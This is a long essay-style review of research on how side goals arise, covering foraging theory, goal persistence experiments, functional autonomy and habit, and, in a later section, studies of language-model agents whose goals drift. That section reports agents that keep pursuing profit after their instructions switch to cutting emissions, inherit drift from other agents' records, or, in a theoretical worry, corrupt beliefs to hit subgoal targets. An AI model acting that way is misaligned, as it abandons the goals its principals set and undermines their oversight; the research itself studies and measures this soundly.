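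In principle, a psychologist could estimate F and c from a month's record of when the student switched, then predict when she would switch in the following month. But according to Revelle and Condon, few researchers tested the simulations against human behaviour, though Blankenship's 1987 study of achievement was an important exception. Revelle himself simulated a conversation as a competition between people's tendencies to talk, but changing only the size of the group did not reproduce the finding that extraverts take a larger share of the talking in larger groups.

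### Leaving when the returns fall

Biologists who study foraging explain switching by comparing returns. According to the *marginal value theorem*, which Eric Charnov published in 1976, an animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of finding food there drops to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time. Suppose a bird picks 100 × t ÷ (t + 4) berries in its first t minutes in a bush, and all the bushes are alike and nine minutes apart. The bird should leave each bush after six minutes, when it has picked 60 berries and its rate has dropped to four berries a minute, which equals its average over the 15 minutes of travelling and picking.

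| Minutes in each bush | Berries from each bush | Berries per minute when it leaves | Average per minute, including the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 60 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 75 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

The bird does best by leaving after six minutes, when both rates are 4. If the next bush were only one minute away, it should leave after two minutes.

The student's inbox is seconds away, so by this rule even a small drop in her progress on the thesis would justify a visit. Getting back into a chapter takes much longer, which should keep her in the inbox once she is there. But the rule assumes that the animal knows the average for its habitat, without explaining how the animal learns it. It also specifies when to leave but not where to go, so it would fit equally well if the student started her paper instead.

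The marginal value rule and the dynamics of action differ in what they predict when work yields a constant rate of return. If the thesis and everything else always yielded the same returns, the student would have no reason to leave under the rule. Atkinson and Birch would expect her to leave anyway once another tendency had grown strong enough. But regular switching in such an experiment would not prove them right, because the effort might come to feel less worthwhile. Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, inferred two hidden states of fatigue that fluctuate from moment to moment over different timescales, and found that both make people less willing to work for a reward. The student might therefore judge her options differently at noon than at nine, even if she would describe her priorities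 the same way.

Falling returns can't explain every switch, because an agent that always waited for them would respond too slowly to a fire. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) describes the nervous system as handling one thing at a time for an organism with many needs. It therefore requires a way to end goals, so that none monopolises it, and a way to interrupt them when something urgent happens. For example, a cook who smells smoke leaves the sauce at once, deals with the smoke, and then returns to the sauce. Simon thought that the interruption mechanism has the properties people usually attribute to emotion.

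A distressed message from a stranger could interrupt the student in this way. That would explain why she switches when a report arrives, but not why she would switch at noon with no new reports. It also wouldn't explain why she stays, since the cook goes back to the sauce after the interruption. She may stay because the mechanism for ending goals works only when a goal has an end point, and maintaining a program has none. Finishing a repair would then release her from that repair but not from the maintenance.

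### Staying too long with a chosen goal

If people switched whenever an alternative became better, they would pick up side goals more easily and also drop them more easily. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024), Holton, Grohn and colleagues tested how readily people abandon a goal they have partly achieved. (The lead author is the neuroscientist Eleanor Holton, not the philosopher Richard Holton.) Thirty people played a game in which they filled nets with octopus, crab or fish. On each turn, they saw how much of each they could add. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so switching meant losing everything in it, and only full nets earned money. The amounts on offer drifted gradually, but on any turn each had a one in ten chance of jumping up and the same chance of dropping sharply.

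Suppose a net holds 40 animals and already contains 20 octopus. Octopus offers have fallen to 2 per turn, and crab offers have risen to 10. If the offers stay roughly the same, filling the net with octopus will take ten more turns, while starting again with crab will take four, so the player should throw the octopus away.

Holton and colleagues compared the players with a computer model that simulated many possible futures for each kind of seafood and selected the one predicted to fill the net fastest. This model predicted people's choices better than simpler rules, such as taking the largest offer, so the players were evidently looking ahead. But they stuck with their current goal more than the model did, and they became more reluctant to switch as the net filled. The researchers measured each person's bias toward staying as the number of turns a switch had to save before the person was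 as likely to switch as to stay.

They also distinguished *temptation*, when an alternative improves, from *frustration*, when the current goal gets worse. As the net filled up, both influenced people's choices less, but temptation's influence fell more. Someone with a nearly full net of octopus would still respond if octopus became much scarcer, but would largely ignore a glut of crab.

### The part that attention plays

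To find out whether players were noticing the alternatives less, Holton and colleagues added a second task. Before each choice, pictures of the three kinds of seafood flashed for half a second at random places on the screen. Players then clicked where each had been, knowing their answers wouldn't affect the game. They were faster and more accurate for the seafood they were collecting, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they had been collecting it, while their accuracy for the other two stayed the same. The players who favoured their current goal most in this task also tended to persist too long (a correlation of 0.50), even though the researchers measured persistence in a separate session.

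The players did that separate session in a brain scanner. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the front of the brain, tracked how full the net was, even between choices. Players whose vmPFC activity tracked this more closely were more likely to persist too long and to favour the current goal in the attention task. In the ventral striatum, a deeper region involved in reward, signals about the value of the alternatives faded as the net filled, while signals about the current goal remained. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex kept tracking the alternatives, which may be how people can still switch.

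Brain scans can't show whether the vmPFC causes persistence, so the researchers gave the game to people with brain damage and analysed the results of 23 of them. The vmPFC was the only region where damage predicted less persistence. Four patients had damage at the spot that the scans had identified. They became as likely to switch as to stay when switching would save nearly four turns fewer than the other patients required, and they were not choosing more randomly. A group of five, identified from the patients' results alone, filled their nets in fewer turns than the other patients and did no worse than healthy people of the same age.

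This is good evidence that the vmPFC contributes to persistence, although it comes from very few patients. The evidence about attention is weaker. Attending more to a goal may make people persist with it, or a strong commitment may cause both the attention and the persistence. Holton and colleagues also could not rule out that the pictures of the current goal attracted attention because the players had come to associate them with reward.

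Some reports suggest that changing activity in the ventral striatum can make a person take up a goal. Koszeghy and Passecker (2026), in *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, propose that the striatum keeps an agent engaged with a goal and that the prefrontal cortex can switch it to another. They cite two patients who received electrical stimulation in the ventral striatum. Within a minute of the current being switched on, one remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral. He planned a visit and went the day after his operation. The other said she wanted to take up bowling again, which she had enjoyed 12 years earlier. Neither had learned anything new about the cathedral or bowling. These are only anecdotes, and the patients might have had the same thoughts without the current, but they are closer to what a theory of side goals has to explain than choices between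 crab and octopus are.

### Progress as momentum

In the fishing game, switching destroyed the player's progress, but the student's thesis doesn't disappear when she answers a bug report, so the result might not apply to her. *Building momentum*, the study of persistence by Sneha Aenugu and John O'Doherty, removed that penalty. Players collected sets of seven cat, hat or car tokens and kept their incomplete sets when they switched. In each block of 30 rounds, one kind of token was easiest to get, and the easiest kind changed with each block.

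Suppose a player has five cat tokens and two hat tokens when the chance of getting a cat token falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the chance of getting a hat token rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Completing the cat set takes two more tokens, or ten rounds on average, while completing the hat set takes five more tokens but just over six rounds, so the player should collect hats. When the best choice wasn't the set closest to completion, people chose the nearly complete set more often. They also went back to it after leaving it. A simple reluctance to switch wouldn't explain this, because going back is a switch.

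Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the pattern by a goal's *momentum*, which is the progress so far multiplied by the current rate of progress. Before the change, the cats have a momentum of 5/7 × 0.8, or 0.57, and the hats 2/7 × 0.2, or 0.06. With an accurate estimate of the new rates, the player would put the momentum at 0.14 for cats and 0.23 for hats, and would switch. But people learn the new rates gradually from what they draw, so they continue with cats for a while. Telling players how unequal the chances were, but not which token was easiest to get, reduced the bias without eliminating it.

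Momentum is easier to compute than a forecast, and in simulations it worked almost as well when the chances changed gradually. It did worse when they reversed suddenly. Momentum might therefore mislead the student when a deadline moves forward by three months, but cause little trouble in an ordinary week.

The momentum model, in which progress makes a goal more attractive, conflicts with Atkinson and Birch's dynamics of action, in which doing something reduces the tendency to do it. Both could be true of different parts of the same pursuit. Closing a bug report might satisfy the student's wish to deal with that report, while the growing program becomes harder to leave. A researcher could test which effect is stronger by interrupting people at different stages of a long task and recording how soon they return to it. People who were further along should return sooner if momentum is stronger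 and later if satisfaction is.

In the more recent *Building agency*, a doctoral thesis defended in May 2026, Aenugu (2027) distinguishes interrupting a goal, intending to return to it, from quitting it. People constantly interrupt long-term goals but rarely quit them. The student has never quit her thesis, and each hour she spends on the program could count as an interruption, which would make it easier for her to drift.

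Aenugu's *Goals as dynamical attractors* describes a pursued goal as an *attractor*, a state to which a system tends to return after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. In the proposed circuit, activity for a goal excites itself and inhibits activity for other goals, while slower signals about progress adjust how stable the state is. This resembles the mutual inhibition in Revelle's model, and it offers an explanation of why switching is hard, since the agent has to overcome the activity that was keeping it on its current goal. The model also suggests why brief interruptions usually do no harm, since a small disturbance leaves the agent on its current goal, while a larger one can move it to another goal, and it won't return without a further disturbance.

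*Goals and subgoals are dissociably represented in hierarchically organized behavior* (Aenugu, 2026) summarises a brain-imaging study of 29 participants that found separate signals for the momentum of goals and of subgoals. Medial frontal, parietal and striatal regions represented the larger goal's momentum, while the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, represented the subgoal's. If subgoals have their own momentum, the student could have found it hard to stop improving her program even while it was still only a means to clean data.

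### Why stubbornness can be useful

In the fishing game, persistence cost people money, but Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that it is often useful outside the laboratory. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe, plan one shopping trip and ask a housemate to pick up the pasta. Persistence also keeps them from abandoning the plan for a takeaway, which will look much more appealing at seven in the evening. A concrete goal can also motivate people when the eventual benefits are too distant or abstract to do so.

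These benefits don't depend on having already invested anything. Holton and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals, and some learned what each goal would require only after choosing. Those participants tended to stick with their choice, although they had not yet put any time or effort into it. The usual explanation of over-persistence, that people hate to waste what they have already invested, can't explain this. People are also much more flexible about means than about goals. Someone planning to make lasagne who finds that the shop has no lasagne sheets may drive across town for some without reconsidering what to cook.

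The argument shows that persistence can be useful, but not that people persist *because* it is useful. Almost any degree of stubbornness would help in some circumstances, so this explanation is easier to test if people adjust their persistence to the situation. Holton and colleagues suggest that commitment should be stronger where there are many alternatives, information is hard to get, or temptation is likely. Whether people adjust their commitment this way is still an open question.

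An agent could avoid getting stuck on a bad goal by monitoring its progress on the current goal and looking at alternatives only when that progress drops below some standard, such as its long-run average. This is close to the marginal value rule, and it would explain why frustration still influenced players after temptation had mostly stopped influencing them.

### Protection for whichever goal is under way

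Selective attention, like the filter that Bratman and his colleagues proposed, can protect a goal whether or not the goal deserves it. In the fishing game, players' attention favoured whatever was in the net, including seafood they should have thrown away. If the same happens outside the laboratory, selective attention will help keep the student working on her thesis while she is writing, then on the program once she is absorbed in a repair. Starting on the program would be enough for this to happen, even if she didn't value it more.

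A setback in the program itself, such as a change that breaks half its features, should be more likely to make the student reconsider than a supervisor reminding her how valuable the thesis is. The reminder makes the alternative more attractive, but the attractiveness of alternatives had less and less influence on players as they progressed. Players were most open to alternatives when they had just started a new net, so the student should be most likely to take up a side goal just after finishing a chapter, or when a chapter has stalled.

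The fishing game can't show whether attention stays on a main goal during a side project, because players pursued only one goal at a time and every kind of seafood earned the same payment. The student has both a long-term goal and an immediate task, and her attention might stay on her thesis even while she types code. To test this, researchers could adapt the picture task by flashing words related to each goal while people work on a side project, then comparing how accurately they locate each set of words.

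## How does a means become a goal in its own right?

If the student's program had stayed a subgoal, she would have stopped working on it once her data were clean. Momentum and selective attention may explain why she finds it hard to leave a repair halfway through, but not why she still cares about the program when she has nothing half finished. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that people commonly take something up as a means and continue with it after the original purpose has disappeared.

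### Motives that outlast their origins

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but do not continue to depend on them, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. He called this independence *functional autonomy*. He was arguing against theories that traced every adult motive to a few basic drives. William McDougall, for instance, thought that a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac drew its energy from the same parental instinct as a mother's care for her children.

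One of Allport's examples is a man who goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. Another is a workman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work no longer earns him praise and may cost him money. A student may choose a course because it meets at a convenient hour and become absorbed in the subject for life. Allport also describes a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child partly because she fears what the neighbours would say. Years later the child is a criminal and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. Her case is the most persuasive because one of her original motives, fear of the neighbours' criticism, would now lead her to stop supporting him.

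The other cases are less clear, because a new motive may have replaced the old one. The banker might miss the company of a crew rather than the sea. A new motive is enough to turn a subgoal into a side goal, but not to make it functionally autonomous. If the student now maintains her program to be thanked, it is still a means, though no longer to her thesis, and she should give it up if she finds an easier way to get the same thanks.

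Allport also cited animal experiments, but several of them don't clearly show an animal pursuing a goal. One researcher twice coated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries into a film, which made the rats scratch and clean their ears. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears very often. Allport also mentions a mollusc that burrows and reappears with the tide, and keeps to this rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. Neither animal was looking for new ways to achieve a result, so these behaviours are closer to habits, which can outlast their purpose without becoming goals.

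### Does naming the change explain it?

McDougall raised an objection that Allport took seriously. If a means can acquire motivating force of its own, then the skills people practise most should motivate them most. But people walk and dress every day for decades without developing a passion for either.

Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still acquiring it. A learner driver wants to drive, but an experienced driver usually just wants to get somewhere. Lasting interests such as art or science keep motivating people because nobody ever completes them. He pointed to experiments in which people returned to a task after researchers interrupted them, even against considerable opposition. This suggests that the student's two uses of her program differ. She finished cleaning her own data, but there is always another bug to fix in a program that strangers use.

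If the reply is right, she would lose interest in the program if it ever stopped needing changes. But the reply doesn't explain why she became attached to the program rather than to her other work, since her thesis is also unfinished and her short paper is nowhere near finished. Allport can also protect the theory by saying that any skill that still motivates someone must be imperfect, as he does with the craftsman who is never satisfied.

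This is why functional autonomy can look like a name for the change rather than an explanation of it. Allport describes the activity before the change, when it served a purpose, and after, when it doesn't need one. He says much less about how the change happens or which of a person's many means will go through it. For example, the student has also used a text editor every day for years, but it is still only a means for her, and she would replace it tomorrow if a better one came out.

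In Allport's defence, it can be useful to know that a motive no longer depends on its origin, even without knowing how it became independent. He cites a man who traced his intense phobia to a fright from a locomotive early in his life. The man stayed afraid even after learning how the fear began. Similarly, reminding the student that she wrote the program only to clean her data might not weaken her interest in it.

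### When an activity and its goal merge

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, hold that people experience an activity as its own end when they stop perceiving it as separate from the goal it serves. They call this *means-ends fusion* and treat it as a matter of degree. Someone strolling in the park would find it odd to be asked what the stroll was for, but the same walk is plainly a means when it is part of a commute.

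The theory lists four conditions that encourage fusion. If the student writes bug reports to be useful to people and her thesis to get a doctorate, the bug reports meet these conditions much better than the thesis does.

| Condition | Answering bug reports | Writing a thesis chapter |
|---|---|---|
| The activity and the goal have often gone together | She has made dozens of repairs, and people thanked her for most of them | She has finished few chapters, and none has brought her the doctorate |
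| The activity serves this goal and few others, and few other activities serve it | Little else in her week makes her useful to strangers | The doctorate also depends on measurements and an examination |
| The activity resembles the goal | Helping someone is much like being useful | Formatting references is not much like being a doctor of anything |
| The goal follows soon after the activity | Thanks arrive within hours | The doctorate is more than a year away |

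On this account, the program fused with a goal she happened to achieve while working on it, rather than with the thesis it had originally served. This would explain why the text editor never became an end for her, since using it never achieved anything distinctive.

### Experiments on fusion

In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley review the evidence, including work on repeatedly pairing an activity with a reward. A pigeon that has learned to peck for food becomes visibly excited while pecking, before any food arrives. In a computer game studied by Melnikoff and colleagues, people found clicking on tiles more absorbing when clicking was more strongly associated with winning a bonus.

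Other experiments test whether a second goal weakens the connection with the first. In a well-known 1973 study, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett offered children an award for drawing. The children who had received an award were much less likely to draw once they no longer expected one. Fishbach and Woolley argue that the award diluted the association between drawing and self-expression. In a later experiment, children aged three to five ate fewer carrots or crackers when researchers told them the food would help them read or count. If the theory is right, paying the student for each repair and then stopping could leave her less interested in repairs than she was before the payments began.

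Extra reasons don't always have this effect. Fishbach and Woolley report that firefighters who both enjoyed their work and wanted to help others signed up for more overtime than those with only one of these motives. Allport had earlier cited industrial research in which workers sped up for special incentives and kept up the faster pace after the incentives ended. Fishbach and Woolley argue that rewards do harm when a person already has enough reason to act and doesn't expect a reward, but can help when the person has too little reason or sees the reward as a normal part of the activity, as with wages. This is plausible, but the theory can fit either result unless a researcher establishes beforehand whether someone has too few reasons or too many.

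A bigger problem with using these experiments to explain side goals is that neither shows an agent pursuing a means after it has stopped serving its original purpose. The children in the 1973 study had been drawing for its own sake, and the award made drawing partly a means, which is the reverse of the change in question. The pigeon values pecking while pecking still produces food. The closest example in this research is a test in which experimenters tell people that the session is over and record whether they continue the task anyway, but staying a few minutes to finish a story is a weaker example than maintaining a program for eight months.

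Fusion and functional autonomy also lead to different predictions about what happens when an activity stops serving its original purpose. For Allport, the activity is no longer connected to that purpose, so removing the purpose should make little difference. On the fusion account, the two are so closely connected that the person no longer tells them apart. If strangers stopped thanking the student and she learned that few of them found her repairs useful, Allport would expect her to carry on, while fusion should gradually break down as the activity and the goal stopped occurring together. Free software projects often lose their users, so this could be tested outside a laboratory.

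### Acquiring a final goal on purpose

People sometimes acquire a new end deliberately. Someone who retires from the army at 45 and finds her days empty may look for a vocation, settle on teaching, and come to care about it for its own sake. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, points out that we can criticise the choice of a means by asking whether it helps to secure a further end. A final end has no further end behind it, so we can't justify choosing it in this way, and it seems we can have no reason to choose it at all.

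His solution is the *maieutic* end (from the Greek word for midwifery), which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. Having something to live for is an example, because the only way to achieve it is to start caring about something else. The former soldier therefore has an instrumental reason to *acquire* teaching as an end, although once she has it, she teaches for the sake of teaching.

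This also explains why the new end can outlive the reason for adopting it. If she only ever taught to have a purpose, her pupils would matter to her no more than any other way of filling her days, and she would still lack something to live for. Her plan succeeds only if she comes to care about teaching independently of the plan. She took up teaching because her days were empty, but she can keep teaching after they no longer are.

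This account explains why someone might seek a new goal, but leaves open how she comes to care about it. The former soldier can decide to enrol on a teaching course, but she can't simply decide to care about long division. She has to teach for a while and hope that she comes to care. If she does, functional autonomy or fusion may be the cause, and the maieutic end explains only why she put herself in a position where that could happen. The account also fits the student poorly, since she wasn't looking for a purpose when she put the program online. At most, if her second year was lonely, wanting to be useful might have given her a reason to spend more time on the program.

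People might also keep pursuing a new end because the way they see themselves has changed. The essay *On Goal-Models* suggests that people choose goals and plans that fit their idea of who they are, and avoid evidence that might contradict it. The discussion following the essay adds that identities ultimately come from past rewards, but that people will put up with a great deal to keep an established identity. The student might then continue long after people stopped thanking her, because giving up the program would mean she was no longer a maintainer. This is speculation, but a researcher could test it by asking new maintainers how they describe themselves and checking whether those who say "I'm a maintainer" continue longer than equally busy people who say "I'm helping out".

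### What a subgoal must leave intact

Means and ends also differ in what an agent is willing to damage for them. Suppose the student's laptop is full and her program needs more space to run. While the program is a means to her thesis, she won't delete her raw measurements to make room. She needs no separate rule against it, because a subgoal is worth achieving only if the rest of the plan still works afterwards. If running the program were her only goal, she would have no reason to keep the measurements.

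The restriction is broader when she can't predict what the larger plan will require, so she keeps old versions of the data in case a later chapter needs them. If her supervisor and a technician are working towards the same result, she also has a reason to label her files clearly and tell them what she has changed. A subgoal therefore gives an agent reasons to conserve resources and be predictable, whereas a final goal does so only when such behaviour happens to help achieve it.

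If this is right, we may be able to tell early that a means is turning into an end. While the program is still useful to the thesis, the student can look for the first time she harmed the thesis for the program's sake, perhaps by putting off a chapter to fix a bug that had no effect on her own data.

The sign can be wrong in both directions. People sometimes damage a plan while pursuing a subgoal only because they misjudged the consequences. Someone with two final goals will usually protect each from the other. If the student valued both the program and the thesis for their own sake, she still wouldn't delete the measurements, so her restraint doesn't prove that the program is only a means.

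### Subgoals that nobody is supervising

Suppose an agent wants caffeine and decides on coffee. It starts a subprocess, a part of its thinking with the narrower job of getting coffee. But the coffee machine is broken, so the agent decides to have tea instead. The subprocess should stop. If it kept planning a trip to the coffee shop, or interfered with making the tea, it would get in the agent's way.

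The example suggests replacing the distinction between means and ends with one between *managed* and *unmanaged* processes. A managed process works within a limited area and can't consider certain options, and the process that started it can change it or shut it down. An unmanaged process has no such limits. Most processes fall somewhere in between. Close management tends to rule out many useful ideas along with a few harmful ones. An agent can avoid some of this loss by relying on processes that already favour cooperation, much as an employer can hire someone trustworthy and leave them alone.

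On this view, a lapse in supervision is enough to turn a means into a side goal, even if the agent's values don't change. At first, whenever the student worked on the program, she asked herself whether the change would help clean her data. Once the data were clean, she stopped asking, and then she had no regular occasion to check what the work was for.

One objection is that the human brain probably doesn't contain several planners. Working out a complicated plan seems to need much of the brain at once, so people plan for one goal at a time. A single planner handles coffee, then tea, and goals compete for its attention through fairly simple associations with past reward. People do sometimes seem to scheme against themselves. For example, someone trying to save money may feel an urge to order a pizza quickly, before the cost comes to mind. But a learned association between thinking about the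 cost and being disappointed could produce the same haste. A defender of separate planners can answer that people pursue status for years while hiding it from themselves, which looks like more than a simple association.

It is also misleading to call a process managed if nothing is actively controlling it. Some processes, such as good reflexes, are useful only because evolution or training selected them, and they work without supervision.

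This dispute matters less for explaining side goals than it might seem. If people have a single planner, it manages a goal to the extent that it returns to the main goal and checks whether the current work still serves it. On both versions, regularly interrupting work for this check should keep subgoals from turning into side goals. Neither version explains why the student's supervision lapsed for the program but not for the dozens of other small tasks her thesis required.

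Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who work on the theory of artificial agents, raised a related worry about subprocesses that optimise for their own targets. An agent that hands part of a problem to a subprocess has to specify what counts as success, and this will often differ slightly from what the agent as a whole is trying to achieve. The difference may be harmless if the subprocess is weak, but a powerful one may find ways to hit its target that defeat the larger goal. For example, one part of an agent might form accurate beliefs while another gets results, which it measures by those beliefs. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it could get excellent results by corrupting the beliefs. In such a case the target was the subprocess's end from the start, rather than a means that became one, although the designers regarded it only as a means. Reward functions that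 give an agent credit for the means can create the same problem.

### When a temporary task takes over a software agent

Researchers can watch a subgoal take over step by step in software agents. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift in language-model agents as a temporary subgoal dominating the overall goal. In one of its examples, an agent must identify an actress before it can answer a question. Its first search finds her, but it runs three more searches about the same film before moving on. In another example, several agents share a task, and the one that verifies answers keeps rejecting ones that are already good enough.

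Shen and colleagues trained a separate model to watch such agents and step in when they went off course, which is close to adding a manager in the coffee example. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, an untrained supervisor raised scores by only 1.84 points. After training, the supervisor raised them by 6.66 points while stepping in less than once per task on average, and by 17.11 points when it stepped in most often. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor made performance worse, while the trained one improved it by 5.34 points. Supervision evidently helps if the supervisor can judge when to interrupt. But the improvement doesn't show that an agent making three unnecessary searches had acquired a new goal, because it may just have failed to notice that it was finished.

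### Testing whether a means becomes permanent

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked more directly for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an AI system permanently adopts an instrumental goal. They had language models act as a portfolio manager at an invented company, whose main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. As a step towards that goal, the agent first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice this and switch to the main goal. The first phase lasted up to 64 simulated quarters, and the researchers scored the agent on the next ten.

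They measured drift in two ways, each by comparison with a run in which the agent had pursued low emissions from the beginning:

- Drift through action is the share of the budget that went to low-emission stocks in the comparison run, minus the share in the test run.
- Drift through inaction is the share of the final portfolio still in the old profitable stocks, minus the share in the comparison run.

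Negative results count as zero. If the agent put 90% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the comparison run and 65% in the test run, its score for action is 0.25.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted more after longer first phases, but how much they drifted varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, including those with added pressure to pursue profit, and drifted only slightly through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. Without added pressure, for instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.

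This pattern counts against the idea that profit had become an end for Haiku, because an agent pursuing profit for its own sake would spend new money on it. GPT-4o mini is a better candidate. When the researchers asked it at the end of a run what its goal was, its answer usually differed from the goal in its instructions. But in that version of the experiment, the agent had also been receiving messages that argued for profit, so it may have picked up the goal from them.

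Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. They replaced the whole first phase with one long message that repeated a single token, the small unit of text that language models process. Most drift scores were much lower, so the length of the record alone doesn't explain the drift. Then they kept the messages to the agent but replaced all its earlier replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies. Random strings have nothing to do with profit, so this drift can't have come from profit turning into an end. The agents were apparently continuing the pattern of their earlier replies. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

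In a third test, two models continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet drifted through action for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini. This may be because Sonnet's records contained more reminders of the main goal. But a large gap between the models remained, and most of the individual differences were not significant.

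### Drift taken over from another agent

The newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* kept almost perfectly to a profit goal for 30 steps, despite messages urging them to cut emissions. But when they had to continue a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift and generally increased it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini still kept to the assigned goal.

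A model that takes over another agent's record has never itself used the goal in that record as a means, whereas Allport's banker did once go to sea for the money. This difference may matter little, because a language-model agent usually knows about its own earlier steps in a task only through the record. The models' investments after the planned switch from cutting emissions to making a profit are more informative. When they continued such a record from GPT-4o-mini, most identified the new goal and consistently put new money into profitable stocks, but they failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held. As with Haiku, an agent that had made low emissions its end would have put the new money into environmental stocks.

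Some of this may be misunderstanding. Under a vaguer prompt, GPT-5-mini also failed to follow the profit goal fully after taking over a record in which an agent had drifted from it. It followed the goal consistently once the prompt spelled out that the budget included the stocks it already held. A clearer prompt probably wouldn't have fixed the behavior if a means had become an end. Most models also recovered much better in a second simulation, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room.

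Another test comes closer to showing agents keep a goal after the reason for it is gone. The researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued to pursue profit fully, rather than just holding on to old stocks. The version of Claude that reasons before answering switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. However, profit was the assigned goal in this test, not a means to one, and the models that kept pursuing it may never have noticed the new instructions.

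### Losing a goal without gaining one

An agent can also stop pursuing its goal without another goal taking over. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In *commitment drift*, the goal is missing from what the agent consults when it acts. In *binding drift*, the agent still has the goal but connects it to the wrong object, as if the student set out to repair one file but edited another.

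Arjmandi built an agent for puzzle games in which a language model proposes actions and ordinary code tracks the agent's beliefs and commitments. He could switch off the store of commitments separately from the mechanism that connects goals with objects. The agent abandoned its plan on 0% of scored steps with the store on and 100% with it off, while the rate of binding errors stayed at zero. Switching off the mechanism that connects goals with objects changed neither rate, because the code still checked which object each action hit.

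The contrast is less impressive than it looks. With the store off, the code still worked out which plan the full system would have followed but never showed it to the agent, which could hardly be expected to follow a plan it couldn't see. The main comparison also comes from one game, the score without the store was defined in only two of three runs, and the agent completed no level in any of the 52 runs. The experiment does show how completely an agent can fail to follow a plan when no rival goal is involved, so a high drift score can't by itself show that a means has become an end.

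To show that a means has become a goal in its own right, an experiment would have to make the agent work for it after it is no longer needed. Researchers could have an agent pursue profit as a step towards low emissions, tell it clearly that it no longer needs profit, and then take away the trading tool it had used. If the agent looked for an unfamiliar way to make money, even though this meant higher emissions, copying an old pattern would be a poor explanation. The student would pass this part of the test, since she is willing to move her program to a new site to keep it going. To find out whether she wants the program for itself, someone would also have to offer her an easier way to be as useful to as many grateful strangers, and see whether she took it.

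## Can habit start the pursuit of a goal?

By the eighth month, the student opens her bug reports as soon as she sits down, before thinking about what to do that day. This looks like a habit, which would explain why her views about the thesis make so little difference. Psychologists usually define a habit as a response that a familiar context triggers, regardless of how much the person now values its outcome. Someone with a goal, by contrast, works towards an outcome and finds new means when the old ones fail. Habit therefore seems able to explain why she opens the reports, but not why she would care what happens to the program.

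### Telling habits from goal-directed actions

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, set two conditions for calling an action goal-directed: the agent must know what the action leads to, and must want that outcome when choosing. Researchers check both with the *outcome-devaluation test*, which Adams used in the experiment described earlier. Once the rats associated the lever's food with illness, those with moderate training passed the test by leaving the lever alone, while those with extensive training failed by continuing to press it.

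De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that experimenters can also devalue the food by letting the rat eat its fill, and that pressing the lever produces nothing during the test. If pressing still produced food, the rat could learn during the test that it was no longer worthwhile. Since no food comes, a rat that presses less must be combining what it already knows about the lever with how much it now wants the food.

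Failing the devaluation test is weaker evidence of habit than passing it is of goal-directed action. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) points out that an agent might also fail because it was confused or had forgotten what the action led to. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they don't devalue the outcome enough. For example, a person who still wants another crisp has a good reason to keep pressing the button for crisps.

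Balleine and Dezfouli also note that when pressing does deliver the unwanted food, even extensively trained rats soon stop. Habits are easy to correct if the bad result follows at once. The student doesn't get this correction, because people thank her within hours of a repair, while the harm to her thesis shows only after months.

To apply the test to her, suppose she learns one evening that all her users have switched to a better program. If she opens the bug reports the next morning, finds nothing and turns to her chapter, she was acting from habit, but if she starts looking for new users, she has a goal.

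### Choosing a goal by habit and planning the means

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, proposed that people can choose a goal by habit and then plan how to achieve it. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) explain why this would be efficient. At any moment a person could pursue an enormous number of goals, and nobody has time to work out what each would bring. Relying on which goals have been rewarding in the same situation before is much quicker. A journalist, for example, doesn't need to reconsider every morning whether interviews are worthwhile, but she does have to plan each one, because reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a political dissident.

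In one version of Cushman and Morris's task, participants repeatedly chose between two actions drawn from a set of four. Some actions usually led to a blue state and others to a red one, and either state could bring a reward. Every action had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead.

Suppose actions 1 and 3 both usually lead to blue. Someone takes action 1, lands on green by chance and wins a reward. How this affects her later choices depends on how she makes them.

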